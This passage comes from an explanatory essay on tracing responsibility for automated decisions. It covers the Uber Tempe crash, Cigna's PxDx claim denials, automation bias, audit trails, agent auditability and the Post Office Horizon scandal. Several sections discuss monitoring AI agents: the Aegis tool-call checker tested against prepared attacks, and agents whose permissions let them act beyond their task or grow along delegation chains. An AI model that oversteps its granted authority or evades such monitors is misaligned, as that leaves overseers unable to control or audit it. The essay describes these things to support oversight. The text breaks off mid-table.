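Ryan and colleagues, at the University of York, drew two diagrams of the crash. The first links each actor to its tasks, such as "monitoring safety driver attentiveness" for Uber. The second shows how each task went wrong, using words such as "late" or "insufficient", and relabels the links as causal, moral or legal responsibility. The researchers also list eight findings about the crash and the emergency response. Four concern Uber: limited monitoring of drivers, limited risk analysis, the deactivated brakes and a weak safety culture. They count all four as causes but list liability for each as "not tested", and only the operator was found liable.

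The diagrams show Uber as an institution because public material does not name the people who carried out its tasks. The York team describe this as an example of the problem of many hands, because they could not trace the failures to individual decisions. The public record shows where the operator was looking to within a second, but it does not identify who decided that one operator was enough. The diagrams also leave out the pedestrian, because she had no task in running the system.

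The model is less useful for deciding who deserved blame. The researchers mark the operator as blameworthy partly because of her guilty plea, so the diagram cannot independently confirm that the outcome was fair. They treat Uber's poor risk analysis as a cause but not a moral failing, because staff were under pressure to deliver and may not have acted voluntarily, but this seems lenient toward whoever applied the pressure.

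The operator only partly fits Elish's description. She had a clear view and working brakes, and she broke a rule she had been taught, so some of the blame was hers. The injustice is mainly that nobody else faced a comparable inquiry. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter, Fearnley and colleagues (2025) propose that engineers include responsibility models in a system's safety justification. These models could show before an accident that one person is carrying too much of the risk.

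### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to review claims for certain tests and treatments. Software checks whether the diagnosis on the claim is one for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial.

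In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, citing internal documents, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. ProPublica attributes the average to Cigna's documents but doesn't explain how the company calculated it. A former Cigna doctor said that the doctors simply "click and submit", and that 50 cases took ten seconds. If they signed denials in batches, the average doesn't measure the time spent on individual claims, and perhaps nobody looked at any single claim for even 1.2 seconds.

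In a press release, Cigna (2023) complained of media misrepresentations and described PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster. In a longer statement, Cigna said the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures, takes place after treatment and involves no algorithms or AI. It added that 94% of the claims are paid automatically and that medical directors review those whose codes do not match. The statement did not address the 1.2 seconds. The 94% is also irrelevant here, since it describes claims the software approved. A more useful figure would be how often a medical director looked at a mismatch and decided to pay anyway.

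Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that a promise of a medical director's decision cannot mean that an algorithm decides and the director merely "pushes the button". The court had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so it made no finding about how long the reviews took. Cigna (2025) has since admitted in its formal answer that it used PxDx to determine medical necessity, but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and the allegation about the 1.2 seconds.

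Records also helped the company. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter and that there were no such letters for three of the six plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after. These three plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so the court dismissed their claims about PxDx. In their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, the remaining parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under their proposed timetable, arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would continue until March 2027. The court had earlier scheduled a trial for November 2027.

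### Can reviewers learn to resist the machine?

Reviewers might check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a similar cockpit task. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have the same benefit. Cigna gave its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, which seems close to accountability for speed.

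The result may not carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling airline pilots they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more, but an employer cannot create that feeling just by telling people they are accountable.

Training does not reliably solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had been trained to use AI. They diagnosed six cases with advice from a chatbot. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in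 the second. The trial was small and used written cases, but the doctors had the expertise to notice the errors.

Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied hiring, where there is often no clearly correct answer to check against. They asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Giving someone like Herbert, the personnel manager in the earlier example, the final say would offer little protection against a biased system.

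The effort of disagreeing also affects reviewers' decisions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 participants check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct any error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

### Should the law rely on human oversight?

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argues that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, while shifting responsibility from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public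 would then have a chance to review and reject the plan.

There is still a good case for human review, because software like PxDx compares codes, which may not fit a patient's circumstances. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose story ProPublica told, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, though the test was meant to find one. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Few patients get such a review, though, as Cigna expected only 5% to appeal a PxDx denial.

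Green's evidence is a stronger argument against assuming that oversight works than against having it. His proposal also depends on solving the practical problem of how to measure whether a particular reviewer is really reviewing.

### What would show that a review was real?

**Time spent** is the easiest thing to log. An average of 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file, but a long time proves little, because a reviewer can leave a case open without working on it. Targets also distort the figure. A later ProPublica article, reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group, described Cigna dashboards that allowed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. A former medical director recalled that colleagues complained they could not do the job well in that time. A log full of four-minute reviews might therefore reflect the target rather than the difficulty of the cases.

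**Information displayed** matters because reviewers cannot weigh information they haven't seen. If the caseworker's screen showed only the score and the pass mark, more time would not have revealed the decorator's real finances. A log of which documents the reviewer opened is better evidence than a list of those available, although software can open documents automatically and people can open them without reading them. Information from outside the system also helps, since a reviewer who sees only the model's own summary can check little more than its arithmetic.

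**The override rate** is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. A rate near zero suggests rubber-stamping, but it could also mean that the system is rarely wrong. A higher rate is not necessarily better. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who overrules exactly those 50 and a reviewer who overrules 50 at random both have a rate of 5%. The first leaves no errors, while the second corrects two or three and introduces about 47, leaving roughly 95. Reviewers who know that managers watch the rate can also reach an expected figure by overruling recommendations in low-stakes cases.

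**Accuracy on planted errors** comes closest to measuring what matters. The organisation inserts cases with known mistakes and counts how many the reviewer catches, much as airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images to test their screeners. Small tests are weak evidence. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing nearly 14% of such errors, at the usual 95% confidence level. Planted errors may also be more obvious than real ones, and reviewers may learn to recognise them or hear when a test is coming. The organisation also cannot plant mistakes that nobody has thought of.

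**Workload** helps explain the other figures. Auditors can compare the number of cases per shift with the time a careful review takes, but a monthly average can hide a day when the queue tripled. Managers can also make the load look lighter by counting a batch as one case. A light workload can also be a problem. The Tempe operator had very little to do for most of her trip, which probably made it harder to keep watching.

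An auditor can judge a reviewer's **authority to refuse** better from past refusals than from a job description. The auditor should check whether each refusal stood, how much extra work it caused, and whether the reviewer's targets or pay suffered. An employer can undermine the authority without removing it, for example by sending every refusal to a supervisor who reinstates the original decision. If nobody has ever refused, an auditor would have to ask the reviewers privately what they think would happen if they did.

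## What must be recorded to trace a decision to people?

To check whether the caseworker really reviewed the decorator's application, an auditor needs records from a single afternoon. To trace the refusal to the risk committee, the executive and the supplier's engineers, the auditor needs records that other people made months earlier, some of them at another company. The scoring system's log covers only part of this. An audit trail combines such a log with records of who approved, changed or overrode what, and on what authority.

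*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) describes a method in which an organisation first specifies the explanations it will have to give. A data engineer then searches the application's data flows for the minimum information those explanations require. The same approach works for questions about responsibility. A bank that instead kept whatever its software happened to produce would discover the gaps only when a dispute began.

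### The record of one refusal

The table applies it to the decorator's refusal, with some invented details.

| Field | Entry for the decorator | Question with no answer if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input data and source | Monthly income of £2,150, which the bank calculated from uploaded statements | Was a figure wrong, and who supplied it? |
| Model and configuration version | Model 4.2, with income averaged over three months | Did the executive approve this version and these settings? |
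| Score and pass mark | 612 against 620 | How close was the decision, and what would have changed it? |
| Origin of the pass mark | Risk committee, 14 April, after a report on defaults | Who chose 620, and what did they know? |
| What the caseworker saw | Score, pass mark and recommendation | Could the caseworker have noticed a problem? |
| What the caseworker did | Clicked "confirm" after nine seconds, with no documents open | Did the caseworker judge the case or pass on a result? |
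| Authority | May approve loans up to £15,000, but not below the pass mark | Could the caseworker have said yes? |

The bank has to record where each figure came from as well as its value, because the source helps show who is responsible for a mistake. If the decorator typed in the £2,150, a mistake in it is probably theirs, but if the bank's software misread a statement, the mistake is the bank's. The bank also has to keep the figure as it stood on the day of the decision, because the applicant's credit file may look different a month later.

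The configuration includes settings outside the model. Averaging income over three months instead of twelve could give a decorator a low score after a quiet winter, even though the supplier's model had not changed. If the bank chose that setting, the people to question about it are the bank's staff rather than the supplier's engineers.

Systems that store only the current value of a setting can mislead an investigator. Suppose the committee later lowered the pass mark to 605. A file showing the decorator's 612 beside the new figure would make it look as if the caseworker had refused someone who passed. The bank also needs separate records of the committee's decision and of the change to the software. If the committee had approved 610 and an engineer had typed 620, the decorator should have got the loan, and the typing error would have caused the refusal. An investigator who had only a record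 of the live setting would blame the committee.

Authority is probably the hardest field to fill in. Software can list the buttons each user can press, but what an employer allows its staff to decide may appear only in a policy document or a manager's email. In the table, the caseworker is not allowed to approve anyone below the pass mark, so "confirm" was the only permitted choice. Whoever wrote the rule is responsible for that restriction. All of these fields also depend on knowing who the caseworker was. If six people share the login "lending-team-3", the record doesn't show which of them made the decision.

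*Creditworthiness Assessment Model*, an entry in the online Open Risk Manual, quotes European Banking Authority guidance that tells lenders to ensure the traceability and auditability of their automated models' inputs and outputs. That wording fits the first three rows of the table better than the last four, which concern people.

### Recording the life of a system

Most of what the committee, the executive and the engineers did happened before the decorator applied. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a single record kept throughout a system's life. They designed it for language models, but a credit-scoring model goes through similar stages. The summaries that organisations publish when they release a model soon go out of date, and engineers' version histories often leave out who approved a change.

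The proposed trail begins with the source of the training data and the restrictions that applied to it. It then records which model was chosen, its intended and excluded uses, any adaptation, and the tests that justified release. For deployment, it records the settings in force at each moment and who could change or reverse them. Once the system is running, it adds complaints, incidents, repairs and the results of regular checks.

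The record lists three kinds of human decision in one sequence with the technical events. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a release. A waiver allows a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation, someone vouches for a statement, for example that testing was complete. Each entry names its owner and gives the reason, scope, supporting documents and any conditions.

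Waivers may be the most revealing of these records for questions of blame. Suppose the executive let the scoring model go live for six months without a test on self-employed applicants. A waiver would show that somebody knew the test was missing and accepted the risk. Without one, an investigator could not tell whether somebody had accepted the risk or nobody had thought of the test, and the two cases call for different judgements about what people could foresee.

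Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the proposal with an imagined bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions. A customer follows its guidance and later learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage is unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was live, which instructions and settings it used, which customers it was meant to serve, and who had approved any emergency fixes. At many organisations those facts are scattered across code histories, configuration files and emails. The trail would put them in one place and in order. The bank would still have to interview staff and analyse its logs to find out why this customer got bad advice.

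The architecture has three parts:

- **Capture:** Small pieces of code in the training, deployment and monitoring software send out a structured entry whenever something relevant happens. People enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a form.
- **Store:** The entries go into a ledger that accepts additions but no edits, with a mathematical link between entries that makes later changes detectable.
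- **Use:** Auditors check that the ledger is intact, filter it to reconstruct a period or compare two releases, and export the relevant part as evidence.

All entries share a few core fields, including the time, the actor, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An industry can add requirements, for example that no high-risk system goes live without an earlier approval on record. The core fields do not include an identifier for the individual case, so the bank would need to add one. Without it, the bank could reconstruct everything about the model's release but could not connect it to the decorator.

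The supplier may refuse to hand over its part of the trail because it could reveal trade secrets. It could instead publish a signed reference to an entry, with the model version and a digital fingerprint of the model file. An auditor could then confirm that the bank was running the model the supplier had tested, without seeing the training data.

The researchers also wrote a small software library that implements part of the design. It records training runs, evaluations and requests to a running model, lets people add approvals and waivers from the command line, and checks the ledger for changes. This shows that one record can hold both technical events and human decisions without much change to existing code. The paper describes the extra computing load as modest but gives no measurements. It reports no trial in a working organisation and no study of whether auditors could use the records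 to answer real questions. The library does nothing to keep the ledger's contents confidential. It is also unclear whether people would use the forms honestly, since a manager could type "risk acceptable" as the reason for every approval and the ledger would record it.

### Provenance as a graph

A log lists events in chronological order, but an investigator usually wants to follow the connections between them, such as from a refusal to the pass mark that led to it, and then to the meeting that set the pass mark. A record of these connections is called provenance. The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) is a standard way to describe it.

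The model has three basic types. An entity is a thing, whether physical, digital or conceptual, such as the decorator's application or the pass mark. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. Named relations connect them into a graph, part of which might look like this for the loan:

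| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | was generated by | Caseworker's review |
| Caseworker's review | used | Score of 612 |
| Caseworker's review | used | Pass mark of 620 |
| Caseworker's review | was associated with | Caseworker |
| Caseworker | acted on behalf of | Bank |
| Score of 612 | was generated by | Scoring run |
| Scoring run | used | Model 4.2 |
| Model 4.2 | was attributed to | Supplier |
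| Pass mark of 620 | was generated by | April meeting |
| April meeting | used | Report on defaults |
| April meeting | was associated with | Risk committee |

Anyone can trace the refusal back to the risk committee in four steps, through the review, the pass mark and the meeting. The graph can also include a plan, meaning the steps an agent intended to follow. If the bank attached its review procedure to the caseworker's review, an auditor could compare the procedure with what happened.

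A record that an activity used something does not prove that the thing influenced the result. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes paint that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, the committee may have had the model's documentation among its papers without anyone opening it. The standard has a separate relation, derivation, for actual influence, but it does not specify how to establish that influence.

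The standard also uses "responsibility" broadly. Running software, such as a grammar checker, can be an agent. A graph that lists the scoring model as an agent is therefore correct, but in the York team's terms it shows causal responsibility and perhaps a role, not blame. Delegation is closer to ordinary usage. When one agent acts on behalf of another, the agent it acts for keeps some responsibility for the outcome. If a student publishes a web page for a university department, the fact that the department asked for it may matter far more than which student published it.

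Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019), in *Decision Provenance*, propose extending such records across organisations, with links that can be followed in both directions. If the supplier discovered a fault in model 4.2, the bank could follow the links forward from the model to every applicant it had scored, including those who never complained because they did not suspect that anything had gone wrong.

There are two ways to collect provenance automatically. Developers can write into each program what it should record, which keeps the records relevant but misses anything the developers did not anticipate. Or the operating system or cloud platform can observe all the data that moves between programs, which misses less but can produce enormous and confusing records. Neither method captures what employees were thinking, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, so someone has to write down why the committee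 chose 620.

### When software acts for someone else

Suppose the bank gives the caseworker an AI agent, which is software that operates other programs, called tools. It collects the decorator's documents, has a credit agency's agent verify the income, then writes and sends the letter. (In PROV, an agent can also be a person or an organisation, but from here on the word means only this kind of software.) One refusal now involves dozens of actions, and some of the software takes its instructions from other software. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the trail Ojewale and colleagues propose covers events such as training and deployment but not a running agent's tool calls, retries and hand-offs.

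The bank would need to give the agent its own identity, separate from the caseworker's. If the agent uses the caseworker's login, all its actions will appear in the log as the caseworker's, including those it takes overnight. The agent would also need credentials that show whom it is acting for, what it may do and when that permission ends. Parts of this already exist. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs its requests to websites, so a site can check that a request came from the agent. The signature does not prove that the user was authorized to make the request.

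The trail can break whenever a task is handed off. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log attributes the call to agent B but does not show that agent A started the task or that agent B selected the add-on while running. For each hand-off, the log would have to record who delegated the task, what the task was and which permissions came with it. An auditor could then check that the permissions did not grow along the way, for example that a caseworker who may read only one applicant's file did not authorise an agent to read everyone's.

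The bank and the credit agency would each hold only part of the chain. They would need at least a shared reference number to match their entries and a contract setting how long each keeps its part. Nian and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem how several organisations could reach a joint verdict when each holds only part of the record.

They list five properties that an agent's record must have before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict:

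- **Action recoverability:** The record has enough detail to reconstruct each relevant action. An entry showing that the agent queried a database is inadequate if it omits the query.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** The record includes the surrounding events. If an agent sends an email that discloses private information, an auditor needs to know whether a policy check had blocked an earlier version.
- **Policy checkability:** An auditor can determine from the record whether the agent broke a given rule.
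- **Responsibility attribution:** The record preserves the whole chain from the person who gave the instruction to the tool that carried it out.
- **Evidence integrity:** An auditor can detect later changes.

The paper's proof about policy checkability shows that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, the record cannot establish whether anyone broke the rule, however many events it contains. Suppose the bank requires two reviewers for any refusal within ten points of the pass mark, such as the decorator's. A log that contains every click but no reviewers' names might not show whether a second person was involved.

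Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. This is only indirect evidence about record-keeping, though software that accepts unchecked commands is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. They also tested a program called Aegis, which checked each tool call before it ran, then allowed it, blocked it or held it for a person to approve. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, negligible beside the seconds a language model takes to respond, so delay is a weak excuse for not recording tool calls. But Aegis captured only part of the chain of delegation above the program that made each call, so it was weakest at showing who was responsible.

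The third set of tests covered cases where logs are missing. The researchers hid statistical signals in each agent's text, then used only the final text to work out which agent had written each part. With four to six agents, they attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test that removed all the agents' identifiers, accuracy in identifying the agent fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. That might give an investigator a lead, but it would be a poor basis for blaming anyone. The method also works only if someone has added the signals in advance.

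The researchers developed all three tools themselves and have not yet audited a deployed system from start to finish. Their main claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, is less informative than it sounds, because they define auditability as the property that makes accountability possible. The five properties are more useful because an organisation can check its own records against them.

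### Did anyone authorise it?

A detailed trace can still fail to show who or what authorized an action. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that developers mostly design traces for finding faults. A trace might show that an agent sent a message but not whose request covered that recipient or which policy allowed it. A coding agent's history may preserve every edit to a shared file without showing why the file was part of the task. The agent's login may let it change far more files than anyone asked it to.

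The table shows how many of 63 public documents about agents clearly described each feature. Of these documents, 46 were research papers, and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| Feature | Documents, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Traces or monitoring | 37 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
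| A way to reverse or repair an action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

At least 20 of the documents with clear traces must therefore have lacked a clear account of the agent's authority. The study did not count how many of the traces themselves omitted it. One person did most of the classification, the sample was not representative, and companies may have controls they do not publish. A complaints procedure is also of little relevance to a research paper on how well an agent writes code. The counts are good evidence of what developers choose to explain in public, but weaker evidence of what deployed systems record.

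Shi and DiFranzo suggest tracing a single consequential action through seven stages. For the decorator's letter, an investigator would ask who permitted the agent to send refusals, which step sent this one, and what evidence connects the two. The investigator would then ask whether anything could have stopped the letter and whether someone independent of the agent checked it. The final questions are how the bank could withdraw the refusal and how the decorator could challenge it. The last is a useful test because the decorator never used the agent and cannot see its logs. Even a complete record may not help the decorator unless the letter carries a reference number that leads to the right entry.

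### The people in the log

Recording everything would expose the people involved. Copies of the decorator's bank statements could end up in several logs, where engineers with no reason to see them could read them and an attacker could steal them. The bank could track the caseworker's every click and pause. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues showing that record-keeping for accountability can change how people work, intensify surveillance and provoke resistance. Such records could also defeat their own purpose if caseworkers open documents mainly so that the log shows they did.

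The first defence is to limit what the records are for. The bank should record a field only if it can name the question about responsibility that the field helps answer. A list of the documents the caseworker opened passes this test, whereas continuous webcam footage would be very intrusive for little added information. The limit should also cover later uses of the records. If managers use the review log to rank caseworkers by speed, as Cigna's scorecards did with its medical directors, staff will have good reason to distrust it.

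Access rules can give each person a different view of the same event. The decorator might see their own data, the score, the pass mark and the name of the office that handles challenges. An auditor would also need versions, permissions and overrides, while an engineer looking for a fault rarely needs an applicant's name. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging access to the trail. They also suggest that entries hold a digital fingerprint of a sensitive document and a pointer to the original, which stays under stricter control. Fingerprints protect long documents better than short values. If credit scores run from 0 to 999, anyone can compute the plain fingerprint of each of the thousand possible scores and find the match.

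Deleting records early protects privacy but may destroy the evidence before the decorator learns that something was wrong. Shi and DiFranzo propose different retention periods for different kinds of action, and preserving selected records once a dispute begins. The bank might keep detailed records of screen activity only while an applicant can still complain, and preserve them if a complaint arrives. This works well for individual complaints but less well for discrimination, which may become visible only when someone compares hundreds of refusals over several years. To detect discrimination, the bank could keep a reduced record with names removed, though a combination of occupation, postcode and income may still identify a person.

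These measures do not fully remove the conflict. Nian and colleagues concede they have not established which privacy protections would leave a record detailed enough for an audit. The conflict is greatest for the caseworker, because the most intrusive records are often the best evidence of whether they really reviewed a case. If the bank recorded screen activity for only a random sample of cases, it would learn how carefully caseworkers usually work, but the sample would probably not include the decorator's case.

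Records of the organisation's own choices raise far fewer privacy problems. The minute of the April meeting contains no customer data and names people only in their official roles, so the bank could keep it for as long as the pass mark is in force and for years afterwards.

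## How can a record be shown to be complete and unaltered?

The decorator's bank keeps its own log and minutes, so it could change them. Anyone who disputes the refusal would want to check those records without trusting the bank. Hundreds of people who ran British Post Office branches needed such a check and did not have one.

### The Horizon shortfalls

In 2000 the Post Office introduced an accounting and sales system called Horizon in all its branches. ICL, which Fujitsu partly owned and later absorbed, designed and operated it. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, had to account to the Post Office through Horizon, a process the High Court judge Fraser (2019) describes in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*. At the start of each trading period of four or five weeks, the cash and stock in the branch were supposed to match Horizon's figures. Horizon then recorded every sale, payment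 and delivery and calculated what the branch should hold at the end. If the subpostmaster counted less, the branch had a shortfall.

A software fault could create a false shortfall. In an invented example, a branch starts with £10,000 in cash, and a customer pays £1,000 into a bank account. Horizon records the deposit twice, so its records show £12,000 in cash when the till contains £11,000. The subpostmaster appears to have lost or taken £1,000 that never existed. She can recount the cash, but she cannot inspect the software for the error.

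The Post Office held subpostmasters liable for shortfalls, which it attributed to their carelessness, error or crime. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites reports that courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. An Act of Parliament quashed most of these convictions in May 2024. *Letter from the Minister for Small Business and Economic Transformation* (McDougall, 2026) committed the government in July 2026 to resolving the overwhelming majority of compensation claims by the end of the year.

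### What the extracts left out

Fujitsu's contract for Horizon specified a very good audit trail. Patterson (2023), in *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, told the public inquiry into the Horizon scandal that the contract had always required a trail of all "Transactions and Events". The 1999 version required the trail to be secure enough that nobody could alter or delete it.

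The Post Office received only an extract of the archived data. Its investigators sent Fujitsu an Audit Record Query, or ARQ, for a branch and a range of dates. Under the 2005 procedure, a Fujitsu analyst copied the relevant files from the archive, rebuilt the branch's messages from them, and used a query tool to select certain fields, generally including the user, counter position, time, product, quantity and value. The analyst exported the selection to an Excel spreadsheet, burned it to a CD and posted it. Fujitsu could not see what the Post Office then passed on to the subpostmaster, or in what form.

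The choice of fields in an extract could change the apparent meaning of a transaction. In October 2012, Horizon automatically reversed a £76.09 phone-bill payment at a branch in Lepton, West Yorkshire, after a communications failure. The standard extract did not distinguish this from a reversal by the subpostmaster, although fuller data in the archive did. Helen Rose, a Post Office fraud analyst, raised the problem in a 2013 internal report because the Post Office was relying on the same kind of extract in court.

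Faults in Horizon would mostly have left traces outside the ARQ data, such as in helpdesk calls and engineers' error records. Patterson said Fujitsu could not confirm that ARQ data alone was enough for a subpostmaster to tell whether Horizon was working correctly. Prosecutors had nonetheless used that data against people whose defence was that Horizon was not working.

The archive also had gaps. In May 2001, while answering a request, Fujitsu found that it could not read the data for six days in August 2000. Tapes at both of its data centres had failed, and a courier then lost one of them. Specialists estimated they could recover only 85% of the data on the other. Using other archives, Fujitsu narrowed the gap to one day. Patterson lists further incidents, including omissions by operators and duplicated transactions. Fujitsu has identified about 2,400 ARQ requests since November 2002 and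 says it could not investigate the reliability of every response.

One of those responses concerned Lee Castleton, who ran the Marine Drive branch in Bridlington. The Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £25,000 and won in 2007. He had represented himself, and the legal costs bankrupted him. When the inquiry asked for the original files behind a spreadsheet for 2 February 2004 from his case, Fujitsu no longer had them. Its retention period for audit data was 18 months until January 2004 and seven years after that, and it did not suspend deletion until 2014. Searches turned up one CD from the branch, but its data began on 12 March, so nobody can now compare the spreadsheet with its source.

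### Remote changes and later warnings

Subpostmasters had long suspected that someone outside their branches could alter their accounts. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible. Fraser had to decide, among other questions, whether the Post Office or Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and whether Horizon logged such changes.

The judge found that Fujitsu could do all three without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. In the original version of Horizon, which ran until 2010, staff could insert a transaction that looked as if it came from the branch. Until 2015, the log of staff with special access recorded when they logged on and off but not what they did. The judge also found that the original version was "not remotely robust" and that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. He regarded the audit data as a better record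 than the management reports on which the Post Office often relied in disputes. But the audit data could not rule out a fault that occurred before the data reached the archive.

Fujitsu now attaches sensible warnings to the records it supplies, and similar warnings would have helped subpostmasters 20 years earlier. The May 2024 version of its *Audit Record Query (ARQ) Request Form* refers the Post Office to the limitations described in Patterson's statement. The form also offers "Interface Interaction" logs, which Fujitsu created for its own support staff, but recommends "in the strongest possible terms" that the Post Office not rely on them when investigating suspected fraud or theft.

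### The presumption that computers work

English law made Horizon's output harder to challenge. According to Computer Weekly, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required proof that a computer was operating properly before a court could use its evidence. Parliament repealed it in 1999 after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended relying on a presumption instead. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) quotes the commission as saying that, without evidence to the contrary, courts will presume that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time". The commission counted computers as mechanical instruments.

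The presumption that a machine was working correctly is reasonable for a speedometer, because a driver can have it tested. It is much less reasonable for a system whose faults are visible only to the company that runs it, because the defendant then needs evidence of a fault that only the other side has.

It is less clear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. The blog Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no case in which anyone quoted it against a subpostmaster. Section 69 also did not guarantee a fair trial, because a rule that requires proof of reliability achieves little if courts accept a routine assurance as proof. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish describes Capture, an earlier Post Office program that stored branch accounts on floppy disks.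 Some subpostmasters who used Capture were also convicted and now want courts to overturn their convictions. Since Capture preceded Horizon, those prosecutions probably took place while section 69 was still in force.

Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. According to the Expert Witness Institute's notice, *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the ministry wanted any change to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. That line may be hard to draw. Software clearly generated the decorator's score of 612. A list of Horizon transactions looks like a recording, but it could contain entries that the software had duplicated or reversed.

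In February 2026 a group of peers proposed restoring something like section 69. In the debate, published in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*, the justice minister Baroness Levitt accepted that the presumption can be an enormous obstacle for defendants. But she argued that the change would also apply to text messages, medical records and printouts from the vehicle licensing agency, and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She was more sympathetic to a rule limited to cases that depend solely or mainly on computer evidence.

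The peers returned in March with a narrower amendment, reproduced on Parallel Parliament. It would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably do so, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answers the objection about text messages, because few defendants would dispute how a phone stored one. Lord Arbuthnot added, citing a letter from the minister, that France, Germany and India all require more proof than England does. The peers withdrew the amendment after he said he had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases.

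*The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's next set of changes to those rules, mostly took effect on 5 October. They changed the rules on vulnerable witnesses but not those on disclosure, expert evidence or hearsay. The presumption therefore appears to remain in place as of early December 2026. Any replacement would also have to address Baroness Kidron's question in the March debate about how people can challenge a system they have no access to.

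### Hashes and hash chains

Cryptography provides part of the answer, because it allows an outsider to detect changes to a log without trusting the organisation that keeps it. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash (32 bytes for SHA-256, a common choice). The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit gives a completely different one. Cryptographers believe that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file, so the hash can be used to identify the file. Researchers have broken older functions such as MD5, so an organisation that keeps records for decades may have to hash them again with a newer function.

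A separate hash for each entry would not reveal a missing entry. A hash chain solves this by including the previous result in each calculation:

link *n* = hash(link *n* − 1, entry *n*)

Each link therefore depends on every entry before it. Suppose the bank requires two caseworkers to look at any refusal within ten points of the pass mark, but only one looked at the decorator's case. After a complaint, somebody changes the logged score from 612 to 602 so that the rule no longer seems to apply. The table uses invented links, shortened to four characters.

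| Entry | Content | Original link | Link recalculated after the change |
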